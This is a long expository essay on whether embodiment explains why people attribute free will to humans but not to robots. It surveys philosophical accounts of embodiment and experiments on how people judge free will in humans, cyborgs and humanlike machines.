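# Does having a body explain why humans have free will and robots do not?

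## What it would mean for the body to make the difference

Free will is the control over one's choices and actions that people commonly think moral responsibility requires. Most people think humans have free will and robots don't. Some explain this difference by the body, since humans are made of flesh and robots of metal and plastic. Others explain it by the mind, or by the fact that a robot does what a programmer told it to do.

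If a woman pockets a wallet that another customer left behind in a coffee shop, nearly everyone will say that she chose to steal it and deserves blame. If a humanoid robot that looks, talks and moves as she does took the wallet in the same way, many people would hesitate to say that it chose freely, and some would blame a person instead, perhaps its maker. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, gave volunteers a similar case about a machine named Sal, which could be distinguished from a human being only by looking inside it, for example with an X-ray. The woman and the robot do the same thing, so something other than the act must explain why people call only one of them free.

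### Free will, agency and intentionality

Philosophers still disagree about how to define free will, but Levy's *Free Will* (2024) reports that they typically take it to be the kind and degree of control that agents need in order to be blameworthy or praiseworthy for what they do. To blame the woman in this sense is to think that she deserves it, whatever good or harm the blame does. A café owner, by contrast, may switch off a thieving robot just to protect the next customer's wallet, without thinking that the robot deserves anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), early modern philosophers widely agreed that this control has two aspects. The first is the freedom to do otherwise, meaning that the woman could have left the wallet where it was. The second is self-determination, meaning that the theft came from her and not from somebody who forced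 her to steal.

Agency, the capacity to act for goals, requires less than free will does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent, in general terms, as a being with the capacity to act, and researchers now readily ascribe some agency to machines. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes AI development as drawing increasingly on the capacity of AI systems to act on the world and on, or with, other agents. But having agency does not by itself make a system responsible for what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a program that plays the Atari game *Space Invaders*. The program adjusts its moves to the situation, learns which ones work and defeats waves of aliens, yet it would be odd to praise it for saving the Earth's cities.

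A mental state has intentionality if it is about something. The woman's belief that the wallet is unattended, for example, is about the wallet. Confusingly, philosophers and psychologists also use the word for doing things on purpose. Someone who knocks the wallet to the floor by accident has not acted intentionally, but her beliefs still have intentionality, because they are about things such as the table and the coffee.

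### What determinism does and does not settle

Much of the dispute about free will concerns determinism, the thesis that prior events completely cause every event. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. On one influential version, an action is free when it comes from mechanisms that enable the agent to recognise reasons and act on them, and those mechanisms may be fully deterministic. Libertarians (in a non-political sense) hold that free will and determinism are incompatible and that humans have free will, so prior events do not settle every human choice. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has free will. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% described themselves as compatibilists.

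None of this yet shows that the woman has free will and the robot does not. If the laws of nature determine what a brain will do as firmly as a program determines what a computer will do, a libertarian has to deny freedom to both, and a compatibilist so far has no reason to deny it to either. A libertarian could reply that brains, unlike digital computers, have indeterminism in the right place. That hypothesis would need evidence, and even if it were true, a machine with a suitable source of chance might also be free.

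For the sceptic, neither humans nor robots have free will, so there is no real difference for a body to explain. The sceptic must still explain why people attribute free will to humans. Galen Strawson (2011), in *Free will*, sets out an argument that nothing can be truly morally responsible, but finds that the experience of choice gives many people a conviction of responsibility that such arguments do not weaken. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* proposes that people mistake their conscious intentions for the causes of their actions, come to believe in their own free will, and then project the belief onto others. This explanation applies only if free will does not exist, because people are not mistaken if their conscious intentions do cause their actions. A sceptic who accepts it must still explain why people project free will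 onto other humans so easily and onto robots so much less.

### Attributing free will and having it

Psychology studies what leads people to attribute free will, which may differ from what would make the attribution correct. People can attribute free will to things that lack it. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* points out that electronic devices do what users or programmers tell them to do, yet people may treat them as if they had free will when they behave in ways characteristic of living things. People even see geometrical shapes moving on a screen as alive. They could presumably also fail to attribute free will to a machine that had every relevant capacity but looked nothing like a living thing.

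Levy doubts that ordinary judgments help settle whether free will is real, because people's untaught physics is wrong in known ways and their untaught metaphysics may be no better. Shepherd gives popular opinion more weight. He holds that a theory of free will that ignores it risks being about something else, and that philosophers who depart from it should be able to justify doing so, though he doesn't think it determines the truth. Shepherd's position seems more workable, since ordinary people use the term "free will" when they praise and blame each other. Even on his view, though, no survey could establish whether a robot is free.

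Levy concedes that psychology can bear on the philosophical question in another way. Philosophers rely on their own intuitions, and a well-established account of where those intuitions come from might discredit them. If the intuition that robots lack free will turned out to be a reaction to seeing metal, it would be poor evidence that being made of metal affects whether something has free will.

### Cause, evidence and ground

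A body may bear on free will in more than one way, and it is easy to mistake a weak connection for a strong one. Bodies cause mental states; hunger, for example, may be why the woman wants the money. Bodies are also evidence of mental states, as when a flushed face and a glance over the shoulder show the other customers that she knows what she is doing. Neither fact makes the body part of what her freedom consists in. List remarks, in a different context, that a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive but does not define that ability. The holder could still drive without the licence, just as the woman would still be free if her face were hidden.

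One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. The body would be a ground of free will if a being were free partly in virtue of having that body, so that the same mind in a different body might not be free. In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall draw a similar distinction between ways consciousness could matter to free will. Many theorists think it matters because it helps humans reason or deliberate. On that account the link is contingent, since a robot or an alien that could reason equally well without consciousness would be no less free. If the link were constitutive, consciousness would be part of what makes a being free, whatever else it helped the being do. We can test the role of the body in the same way, by asking whether a being that acquired the relevant mental states by some other means would be any less free.

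### The argument for the body

The case for the body as a ground runs as follows.

1. A human and a robot could share every mental state relevant to free will.
2. The human would be free and the robot would not.
3. They would differ only in body.
4. So the body grounds the difference in free will.

The robot in the argument is hypothetical. Existing robots may well lack free will, but if that is because they cannot weigh reasons or care about what they do, it does not show that having a body makes the difference. A human body is also not sufficient for free will. A sleepwalker has the same body asleep as when awake, and judges do not attribute the harm he does in his sleep to his free will. It remains an open question whether some feature of the human body is necessary.

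If the premises are true, a modest form of the conclusion is hard to resist, so critics do better to challenge the premises. If two beings differed in free will, and otherwise only in body, then mental states alone would not determine who is free. It would still be unclear which feature of the body matters, since "embodiment" can mean anything from having a physical shape to being alive.

Functionalists reject **premise 2**. They hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, so different materials can realise it. A functionalist can therefore readily accept premise 1, and if she also thinks that free will depends on what a system can do and not on its material, she will conclude that the robot is as free as the human. List supports this conclusion with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that a human being consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each of them a mindless mechanism.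 If humans still have free will, being made of mechanisms cannot by itself rule it out. This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that the robot is a machine. It has less force against someone who thinks that life or vulnerability matters, because cells, unlike microchips, live and die.

Many theorists of embodied cognition, who hold that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain, challenge **premise 1** because they doubt that a robot could have all of the human's relevant mental states. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* offers one possible reason for this doubt. It lists an "endogenous drive" as one of the capacities, meaning a source of goals within the agent that arises from the need to maintain its own internal condition. A robot with no such needs would lack the drive, and premise 1 would be false of it. However, the list concerns artificial systems as well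 as biological ones, so some machine may be able to meet the requirement.

According to *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, some philosophers object that free will belongs only to a conscious mind and never to a human artefact. If a robot lacks free will because it is not conscious, the difference between it and a human is mental, and the body matters only if consciousness needs a particular kind of body.

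**Premise 3** fails if the human and the robot also differ in how they got their aims. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that if another being determines my will, even "by means and instruments under his direction", then the deed is his and not mine. This description fits programmers well. The makers of the Atari program, for example, gave it its only aim.

The strength of this objection depends on what kind of history a free agent must have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a moderate demand from an extreme one. The moderate demand is that agents be able to criticise or revise their aims, wherever the aims came from. But that is a capacity the agent has now, so a robot without it would differ from the human in mind, which again makes premise 1 false. The extreme demand is that agents be the root source of their own aims. Humans fail this test along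 with robots, because every choice would have to rest on earlier choices without end, and nobody chooses the temperament she starts life with. To separate humans from robots, the critic needs a demand between these two, for example one based on the claim that aims deliberately installed by another agent take away freedom in a way that genes and upbringing do not.

### Three claims about mind and body

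The objections to premises 1 and 2 leave three claims to choose between.

- *The mental-state claim:* only mental states and capacities decide whether a being has free will, whatever body realises them.
- *The direct embodiment claim:* two beings with the same mental states could differ in free will because their bodies differ.
- *The indirect embodiment claim:* the body matters because some mental states that free will needs cannot exist without the right kind of body.

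The direct embodiment claim contradicts the mental-state claim, but the indirect one is compatible with it, because a person can consistently hold that mental states determine who is free and that only certain bodies can have those states. The indirect claim is stronger than the observation that bodies cause mental states, because it rules out every other way of getting them. A critic who thinks that installed aims in themselves destroy freedom, whatever the agent's present state of mind, has to reject the mental-state claim, but rejecting it does not support the view that the body makes the difference.

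It is not always clear which claim an author is making. List mentions Keith Farnsworth's suggestion that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that they are not "Kantian wholes", meaning that they lack the kind of self-maintaining organisation found in living things. This is the direct claim if it means that a robot with the same mental states as a human would still lack free will without that organisation, and the indirect claim if it means that a system without it could not have goals of its own.

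### Four combinations of mind and body

An ordinary human and an ordinary robot differ in both mind and body, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Cases that pair a human mind with a robot body, or a robot mind with a human body, help separate the two. The psychologists Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle included all four combinations of mind and body in an experiment that Brown University (2014) describes.

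| | Human body | Artificial body |
|---|---|---|
| **Human mind** | An ordinary human | A cyborg: a human brain in a mechanical body |
| **Artificial mind** | An artificial intelligence in a human body | An advanced robot |

According to the mental-state claim, a human mind moved into the mechanical body stays as free as it was, as long as its states and capacities survive the move. According to the direct claim, the mind could lose its freedom even if it survived intact. On the indirect claim, its freedom depends on whether the new body can sustain the states that the old one did, and defenders of this claim might expect some of those states to fade.

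The grid makes coarser distinctions than the claims it helps to test. The cyborg still has a human brain, which is part of the body and possibly the part that matters most. The artificial minds may differ from the human ones both in what they can do and in where their aims came from, so a difference between the top and bottom rows could be due to either. Monroe and his colleagues added a fifth character who avoids some of these problems, a human whose thoughts cannot control his actions. He has the same kind of body as the ordinary human but lacks one mental capacity.

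## What counts as having a body

In everyday speech, the humanoid robot that takes the wallet has a body, just as the woman does, because it has arms, legs and a face. Anyone who thinks it lacks free will because it is not embodied must be using "embodied" in a narrower sense, and researchers have proposed several.

Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, identified six notions of embodiment in cognitive science and AI. Five concern the kind of body a system needs in order to think. The other, social embodiment, concerns the role of postures, arm movements and facial expressions in social interaction. Adding the body as its owner feels it to those five gives six senses, which run roughly from weak to strong.

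### Physical realisation and coupling

A system is physically realised if some physical thing carries out its processes, which is a very weak requirement. Ziemke quotes the AI researchers Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, who held that intelligence "requires a physical instantiation, a body". But a chatbot is physically instantiated by the servers that run it, and it has no body in any ordinary sense. In the later paper *Embodied AI as Science*, Ziemke points out that even people who regard all thinking as computation accept that a program needs hardware. If the requirement is instead to be a solid object, chairs and tables meet it.

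Ziemke discusses a definition by Tom Quick and colleagues on which a system is embodied if it is coupled to its environment, meaning that at every time when both exist, some possible states of each can change the state of the other. Quick's own example is a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, which counts as embodied because the wind acts on the rock and the rock alters the flow of the wind. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complains that nobody seems able to define embodiment without also covering trivial cases.

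The obvious fix is to require sensors, such as cameras, and effectors, such as wheels or arms. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that an intelligent system needed both. Ziemke does not treat this as a separate sense of having a body, because it is hard to define how a sensor differs from any other channel through which the world affects a thing. That seems too cautious, since a robot uses its camera's signal to choose its next movement and a rock does nothing comparable with the wind. But the requirement does not separate humans from robots, which are built with sensors and effectors. It may not even exclude software, since a chatbot that uses tools can send a search query, read the results and edit a file accordingly.

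### Shape and history

A more demanding sense of embodiment, which Ziemke calls "organismoid", requires a body with at least some of an organism's form and its sensory and motor capacities. One of his simplest examples is a small wheeled robot that Lund, Webb and Hallam used to model how crickets move towards sounds. Its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears, and this spacing reduced the internal processing the robot needed to respond to some sound frequencies and not others. The robot otherwise looked nothing like a cricket, so the reduction came from matching a single bodily measurement.

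The corresponding claim about human thought is more ambitious. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1996 that a neural network with no up and down, or front and back, was overwhelmingly unlikely to learn to generalise as humans do, and that researchers would need to put such networks into humanoid robots. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson trace abstract concepts to bodily experience. Ziemke suggests that if people understand "grasping an idea" through grasping objects, a robot without a hand could hardly understand the phrase. Engineers can give robots hands, and chatbots have since learned to use such phrases fluently without them, though this doesn't settle whether chatbots understand the phrases.

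Embodiment may also depend on a system's history. Riegler counts a system as embodied if it has gained competence within the environment in which it developed. Animals meet this criterion because evolution and growth have fitted them to their surroundings. Some robots may meet it too, since they learn by interacting with the world, and Ziemke mentions researchers who evolved the bodies of robots over many generations. Riegler also allows that computer programs can become embodied if they organise themselves and nobody explicitly designs them. This criterion does not fit neatly into a ranking of definitions from weak to strong, because a program might meet it without having a physical body, and a rock is physical but has not adapted to anything.

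Suppose the robot in the coffee shop left the factory last week with all of the woman's abilities. It would lack her history, but her history is not a feature of her present body. Someone who denies that the robot has free will because it lacks her history rejects premise 3 of the argument for the body, that the woman and the robot differ only in body.

### Living bodies and felt bodies

Ziemke's most restrictive sense is "organismic" embodiment, which only living bodies have. It goes back to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944). *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) explains his contrast between organisms and machines in detail. A watchmaker must make the hands, springs and cogs first and then join them around a centre, whereas a newt grows outwards from a single cell and its organs develop from the growing whole. Uexküll added that machines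 follow rules people built into them, so only people can change the rules or mend the machine, while an organism can repair itself.

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later described the difference in terms of autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces the parts and the boundary that make it up. An autopoietic system keeps its own organisation steady while its material changes, whereas an ordinary self-regulating machine, such as a heater with a thermostat, keeps one variable steady. Cars and robots are not autopoietic, because their parts come from other processes, usually in factories. Some theorists also use autopoiesis to explain agency, but that requires further argument.

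Part of Uexküll's contrast is out of date. He thought a machine's rules could change only through human intervention, but robots that learn now change many of their own. The point about self-production has held up better, though Ziemke does not think it rules out artificial autopoietic systems, which engineers might one day build from self-repairing materials.

A living body can also be felt by the person whose body it is. *Mentalizing Bodies* describes the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's distinction between the body as a biological thing (*Körper* in German) and the body as the person experiences it (*Leib*). A doctor could describe the woman's hand as bone and muscle, but she experiences it as the hand she is reaching with. According to *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind*, a body that only took in sensory input and produced movement would be no different from a robot's, whereas a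 living body feels and senses itself and relies on this feeling to perceive and act.

Defenders of the enactive approach, which explains the mind through the activity of living things, treat the living body and the felt body as closely connected. *Embodiment of intersubjective time* claims that we can distinguish the two only from an observer's point of view. But a patient under general anaesthesia has a living body and probably doesn't feel it, so being alive is not enough for having a felt body. An enactive theorist could accept this and still hold that only living things feel their bodies, which is the claim that matters for robots.

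### Mechanistic and phenomenal embodiment

*Mechanistic versus phenomenal embodiment* (Sharkey and Ziemke, 2001) contrasts two extreme views of embodiment. On the mechanistic view, cognition is embodied in the control system of a machine that senses and acts, and the agent is nothing more than this mechanism. On the phenomenal view, cognition is a process of a living body that has its own perceptual world. Baxter (2007) summarises the paper in *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment*.

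The standard example of mechanistic embodiment is a pair of electronic tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, which Grey Walter built between 1948 and 1950. Each had a photoelectric cell and an electrical contact that served as a sense of touch. The tortoises moved towards moderate light and away from obstacles and bright light. When their batteries ran low, however, the bright light of their hutch attracted them, and they went in to recharge. Ziemke and Sharkey put "hunger" in quotation marks when they describe this behaviour.

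Uexküll used the tick as his example of a subjective world. A tick hangs on a branch until it detects butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then lets go. When it lands on hair, it starts to move around. When it reaches warm skin, it bores in and drinks. A mammal gives off hundreds of stimuli, but only the acid, the hair and the warmth matter to the tick. These three stimuli and the tick's responses to them make up what Uexküll called its *Umwelt*.

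The tortoise and the tick look alike from the outside, because a few cues trigger a few responses in each. Baxter reports that Sharkey and Ziemke give two reasons for treating them differently. The first is that the tick has a living body that maintains itself. The second concerns observers and draws on the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Hans was responding to subtle cues from the people watching, and only they thought that the taps stood for numbers. Similarly, a person who sees a small robot turn towards a lamp may say that it likes light, but this description has meaning only for the person. Sharkey and Ziemke conclude that robots built with the technology of the time could not have "strong" embodiment of either kind, but could have "weak" embodiment, meaning that scientists can usefully study them as if they were organisms.

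The comparison with Hans gives weaker support than the point about living bodies. It shows that people can read too much into behaviour, but Hans was alive, so his case cannot show that being alive prevents this mistake. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) makes a related objection, arguing that a bacterium just does what its state and the forces acting on it determine, as a computer program does. If the meaning of a program's behaviour exists only in the observer's head, the same should be true of the bacterium. Someone who wants to treat the two differently has to show why self-maintenance matters.

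### Why moving a body may not be enough

Robots have become far more capable than Walter's tortoises, and many learn from what they do. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that they are still not embodied in the way organisms are. Supporters of embodied AI point out that a moving machine can control what it perceives next, for example by walking round a box to see the back. Beaulieu and Kriegman reply that this makes learning more efficient but not different in kind. A program that never moved could learn the same facts about cause and effect from enough of the right data. In both cases, engineers have already decided what counts as an input and which actions are possible. A machine with light sensors will not turn them into smoke detectors unless it was designed to. Some machines alter their own parts, but engineers decide which parts they can alter.

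In their view, embodiment is "the perpetual negotiation of the function, design, and integrity of that body". An embodied system is open, because nobody has fixed in advance what it can sense and do, and it also works to keep itself from falling apart. Being able to fall apart isn't enough, since whirlpools and soufflés do that, and neither is sending out warnings. A phone can beep as its battery runs down, but an empty battery has no practical consequences for the phone, which will work just as well once it is recharged.

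Beaulieu and Kriegman's best example of openness is a nonliving system made by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask. He grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied energy only where the circuits showed some sensitivity to sound. The circuits came to respond to sound, although Pask had not designed any component to do so. Beaulieu and Kriegman therefore don't restrict embodiment to living tissue. They conclude that a computer program that could not move through physical space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

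Beaulieu and Kriegman's demand for openness suits species better than individuals. The woman in the coffee shop cannot grow an organ for detecting magnetic fields. Her eyes and ears evolved over a very long time, and Beaulieu and Kriegman credit the achievements of living intelligence to its "antecedent forms". The demand for self-maintenance fits her much better, since her body heals cuts and replaces cells without anyone's help. If their account separates her from the robot, it does so mainly because she maintains herself, which brings the account close to Ziemke's organismic sense.

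### Influencing thought and being part of it

A body can affect thinking without being part of it. Wheeler (2010), in *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind*, describes a "Cartesian" picture on which psychologists can explain how a mind produces intelligent action without considering the details of the body. Embodied cognition rejects this picture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes the field's unifying idea as the view that the body, or its interactions with the environment, "constitute or contribute to" cognition. Contributing to cognition is very different from constituting it, since coffee can contribute to a person's thinking by keeping her awake without being part of her thoughts.

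The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro separates three theses that people defend under the name of embodied cognition.

- *Conceptualisation:* the properties of an organism's body limit the concepts that it can acquire.
- *Replacement:* an organism's interaction with its environment does the work that cognitive scientists had assigned to internal representations, so they can do without the representations.
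- *Constitution:* the body, or even the world outside it, is part of the process of thinking and not only a cause of it.

Lakoff and Johnson's work on metaphor is an example of conceptualisation. Walter's tortoises illustrate replacement, because they find their hutch by following a light, without a map of the room. When a child adds up on her fingers, a defender of constitution could say that moving the fingers is part of her calculation, while an opponent would call it an aid to a calculation that takes place in her brain. The theses are largely independent. For instance, a person's body might have shaped her concepts in childhood but play no part in her thinking now.

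Researchers do not always notice which thesis they are discussing. Ziemke recalls a workshop on embodied AI where one speaker argued that even mathematical thinking is embodied, because it is based on bodily experience. Right afterwards, another participant claimed that an air traffic controller's work is not embodied, presumably because the controller hardly moves. The two claims rest on opposite views of embodiment, but nobody at the workshop remarked on the conflict until long after.

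Constitution is the most contested of Shapiro's theses. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse its defenders of confusing causal influence with constitution. They argue that a bodily process can interact closely with thinking without being part of it. The kidneys, for example, can filter blood only if the heart pumps it to them, yet pumping is not part of filtering. Andy Clark replies that defenders never claimed that close interaction makes a bodily or external thing think by itself. A single neuron does not think by itself either, but it is part of thinking because of what it contributes to a larger process, and a hand or a notebook might qualify in the same way.

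Clark's reply is fair, but it leaves open which contributions are of the right sort, and it gives little help to anyone who wants to exclude robots. If the child's fingers are part of her calculation because of the job they do, then metal fingers that did the same job would be part of a robot's calculation, and a functionalist can accept that. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) hold that embodied cognitive science needs the idea of the body as an autonomous system to be a real alternative to functionalism. On the enactive view they explain, cognition depends constitutively on a *living* body. By contrast, *Some Requirements for Human-like Robots* (2009) accepts as a tautology that a robot that acts in the world must have a body, but rejects the premise that intelligence, or even human intelligence, requires a particular type of body.

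Even if the enactive view is correct, it is primarily about thinking and bears on free will only through what it says about thinking. It therefore counts against premise 1, that a human and a robot could share every relevant mental state, and supports only the indirect embodiment claim.

### Six systems compared

| | Physically realised | Coupled to an environment | Shaped like an organism | Fitted by its history | Living | Felt from within |
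|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot with software tools** | Yes | Yes, a digital one | No | Arguably | No | No good evidence |
| **Agent in a simulated world** | Yes | Yes, a simulated one | Only in simulation | If it learned or evolved there | Disputed | No good evidence |
| **Wheeled robot** | Yes | Yes | In part at most | If it learned or evolved | No | No good evidence |
| **Humanoid robot** | Yes | Yes | Yes | If it learned or evolved | No | No good evidence |
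| **Bacterium** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| **Human** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. The chatbot was trained on a large collection of text, and whether that text was the environment in which it now works depends on one's view of development. The simulated agent is even harder to classify. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* examines whether a moving pattern in a grid of cells that change according to simple local rules could form itself, hold itself together when disturbed, and so count as an agent. Sharkey and Ziemke would presumably reply that a simulation lets scientists treat a pattern only *as if* it maintained itself. But the pattern really does persist or disappear in its own world, with no designer repairing it.

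The humanoid robot has a body in each of the first three senses, so none of them can explain why the woman would be free and the robot not. History separates her from some robots but not from those that have learned or evolved. Living embodiment distinguishes humans from robots more sharply, although Beaulieu and Kriegman mention robots made entirely of living tissue, which are borderline cases. But the bacterium also has living embodiment. *The Shared Origins of Embodiment and Development* traces embodiment through all living things because they all actively maintain themselves. Hardly anyone thinks that bacteria have free will, so being alive could at most be one requirement among several.

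Feeling one's body from within probably distinguishes the woman from both the bacterium and the robot. But this feeling is a mental state, a form of phenomenal consciousness, so a robot that lacks it differs from her in mind. Someone who holds the direct embodiment claim therefore has to rely on life itself and explain why being alive should affect a being's freedom even when it makes no difference to what the being thinks or feels.

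## How people judge free will in humans, robots and mixed cases

People who say that the woman in the coffee shop has free will and the robot doesn't may be responding to the fact that she is alive, or instead to her feelings, her ability to choose, or the fact that nobody programmed her. Psychologists and philosophers have tried to separate these possibilities by describing imaginary agents to volunteers, changing one feature at a time and asking who has free will.

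### A human brain in a mechanical body

Monroe, Dillon and Malle wanted to know whether people tie free will to having a soul or to being able to choose. Their experiment covered all four combinations of mind and body. According to Brown University, the researchers randomly assigned each of 197 online volunteers to read about one of five characters. The character broke seven rules, some more serious than others, and the volunteers rated how much blame he deserved each time. They then answered questions about him, including whether he could choose, whether he could form intentions and whether he had a soul.

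The table shows how the volunteers generally judged each character. The entries for the robot's free will and soul come from a second experiment that used the same character.

| Character | Free will? | Soul? | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary human** | Yes | Yes | Among the most |
| **Human whose thoughts cannot control his actions** | No | Yes | Among the least |
| **Human brain in a mechanical body** | Yes | No | Among the most |
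| **Advanced robot** | No | No | Among the least |
| **Artificial intelligence in a human body** | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The volunteers overwhelmingly said that the cyborg had free will, although only his brain was human. They denied free will to a man with a complete human body because his thoughts could not control his actions. So people do not judge free will simply by whether someone has a human body. However, Brown University gives no average ratings, and the volunteers may have rated the cyborg a little lower than the ordinary human.

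Its account also leaves out the results for the artificial intelligence in a human body, the case that bears most directly on whether the body matters. If people had judged this character as free as an ordinary human, that would suggest a human body makes up for an artificial mind, whereas judging it as unfree as the robot would suggest the body adds nothing. The ordinary human and the cyborg drew the most blame, and the robot and the man without control drew the least, so this character presumably came somewhere in between. That result would be hard to interpret, because the volunteers might have given the character credit for its body or imagined a more capable mind in a human body than in a robot.

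The cyborg case also cannot show whether people care about the mind or the living brain, because the cyborg still has his living brain. To test this, researchers need an agent that has human mental capacities but runs entirely on a computer.

### Souls, choices and other people's control

In the first experiment, volunteers tended to attribute free will and blame to characters they thought could make intentional choices and were not controlled by others. Whether they thought a character had a soul did little to predict these judgments.

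The second experiment tested the soul's role more directly, with 124 new volunteers. Monroe, Dillon and Malle removed the character who was an artificial intelligence in a human body and kept four who covered every combination of soul and choice: an ordinary human (both), a robot (neither), a man who could not control his actions (a soul but no choice) and a cyborg (choice but no soul). Although 68% of the volunteers said they believed in souls, choice and intention again predicted the volunteers' judgments best. According to Brown University, the soul contributed only 7% to predicting free will and nothing to predicting blame. The soul and the psychological capacities also shared some predictive power, but nearly all of it came from the robot. Because the robot lacked both, judgments about it could not show which of them mattered.

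A soul might still matter indirectly. *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint* (Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,596 people, who rated agents without a soul as having less free will. In a statistical analysis, people's belief that these agents were less able to decide consciously explained the whole effect. Monroe's cyborg could evidently still choose, which may be why lacking a soul did not make him seem less free.

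People may treat bodies in the same way. Someone who sees a robot's metal body may doubt that it can decide anything for itself and so call it unfree, without thinking that free will itself depends on flesh. Her reasoning would fit the indirect embodiment claim, although she might be wrong about what metal bodies can do.

Other people's control matters in judging robots because robots have programmers, but humans can lose their freedom in the same way. *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* (Monroe, Brady and Malle, 2016) describes experiments by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter in which somebody coerces a person's behaviour by manipulating her brain. Although she still has a living human body, people tend to deny that she acted freely, to the extent that they think the manipulation bypassed her ability to choose. If people judge programmed robots on the same grounds, they count the programmer's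 control against the robots, not the material the robots are made of.

Perhaps people deny free will to robots because they think of robots as mechanisms and of humans as something more. If so, persuading people that humans are mechanisms too should make them blame humans less. Monroe and colleagues tested this with 1,080 online participants. One group rewrote claims such as that brain activity determines all behaviour, while a control group rewrote neutral facts, such as how much of the Earth the oceans cover. Participants then either had a chance to steal up to a dollar from a stranger or judged a worker who had stolen 80 cents.

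Reading statements about brains weakened people's belief in their own free will. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement with "I have free will" was 66.8 in the group that read them and 82.6 in the control group. But the two groups stole, blamed and punished to about the same degree. In a later experiment, Monroe and colleagues varied how much capacity for choice a wrongdoer seemed to have, which strongly affected people's moral judgments.

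So people can accept, at least during an experiment, that brains determine behaviour and still blame a thief who seems able to choose. This doesn't show what would happen if they stopped believing in free will altogether, because even the group that read about brains mostly agreed that they had free will. It does suggest that a robot's being a mechanism would not stop people from blaming it if they thought it could choose.

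### A machine with no living parts

Sal, the humanoid machine in Shepherd's coffee shop experiment, comes closer than Monroe's cyborg did to the kind of agent needed here. All 179 participants read that machines like Sal had sophisticated computers instead of brains, and movement systems instead of bones, ligaments and muscles. Some also read that these machines felt pain, experienced emotions, saw colours and consciously deliberated. The rest read that the machines behaved just like humans but did none of these things. In the story, Sal noticed a wallet that a man had left on a table and either stole it or returned it.

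Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether Sal had acted of his own free will. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the nonconscious one, on opposite sides of the 3.5 midpoint. (Shepherd's description of the scale reverses its ends, but he clearly reads high numbers as agreement.) It made no difference whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it. Ratings of whether he was responsible, was in control, had decided to act and deserved blame or praise followed the same pattern.

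Both versions of Sal have the same body, so the body cannot explain the two-point gap between them. More importantly for the cyborg problem, people attributed free will to an agent with no living brain. The rating of 4.98 is evidence against the view that ordinary people treat living tissue as a strict requirement.

Sal might still have scored higher with a human body. Shepherd did not include a human in this experiment, but he had asked the same question about a human named Jim in another one, with 144 participants. Jim has a neurological condition that leaves his left hand outside his conscious control. After losing a game of darts for money, he punches the man who beat him. When Jim used his right hand, which he could control, the average free-will rating was 5.80 if the story described him as violent and 5.37 if it described him as peaceful. When he used his left hand, the averages were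 2.91 and 2.14.

The conscious machine scored 0.4 to 0.8 points lower than a man in conscious control of his hand, and the nonconscious machine scored about the same as a violent man whose hand acted without his conscious control. The comparison is rough because the two experiments involved different people and different acts. Shepherd also concedes that some participants may have thought the hand threw the left-handed punch and Jim did nothing. Still, consciousness made a difference of two to three points in both experiments, much more than the gap between the conscious man and the conscious machine.

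Some participants may not have accepted the story of the nonconscious Sal. Shepherd asked whether it made sense to suppose that a machine without consciousness could behave just like a human being. Only 68 of 94 people said it did, compared with 76 of 83 who were asked the corresponding question about a conscious machine. Anyone who took the nonconscious Sal to be conscious would probably have rated him as more free, so Shepherd's result may understate how much consciousness matters to people.

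A more serious problem is that the nonconscious Sal was described as lacking conscious deliberation as well as pain, emotions and the experience of colour. Readers who cared only about deliberation and readers who cared only about feelings would both have rated him as less free.

### The same behaviour from a human and a robot

Nahmias and colleagues compared humans and robots directly. They analysed the answers of 324 students at Georgia State University, some of whom read about humans and some about humanoid robots with bodies of metal, plastic and synthetic materials. The humans and the robots did exactly the same things. One got a hand slammed in a car door, yelled and guarded the hand. Another freed a dog whose paw had caught in a grate and petted its head. Another stood in a shop for a minute before choosing one of two breakfast cereals. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how much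 they agreed with a series of statements. Eight were about free will, for example that the robots could have done otherwise and that their actions were up to them.

The students attributed less free will to the robots than to the humans (t(322) = −12.62, p < .001). The difference was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. They also held the robots less responsible. But the robots' average ratings were near the middle of the scale, so the students seem to have been unsure whether the robots had free will, rather than convinced that they didn't.

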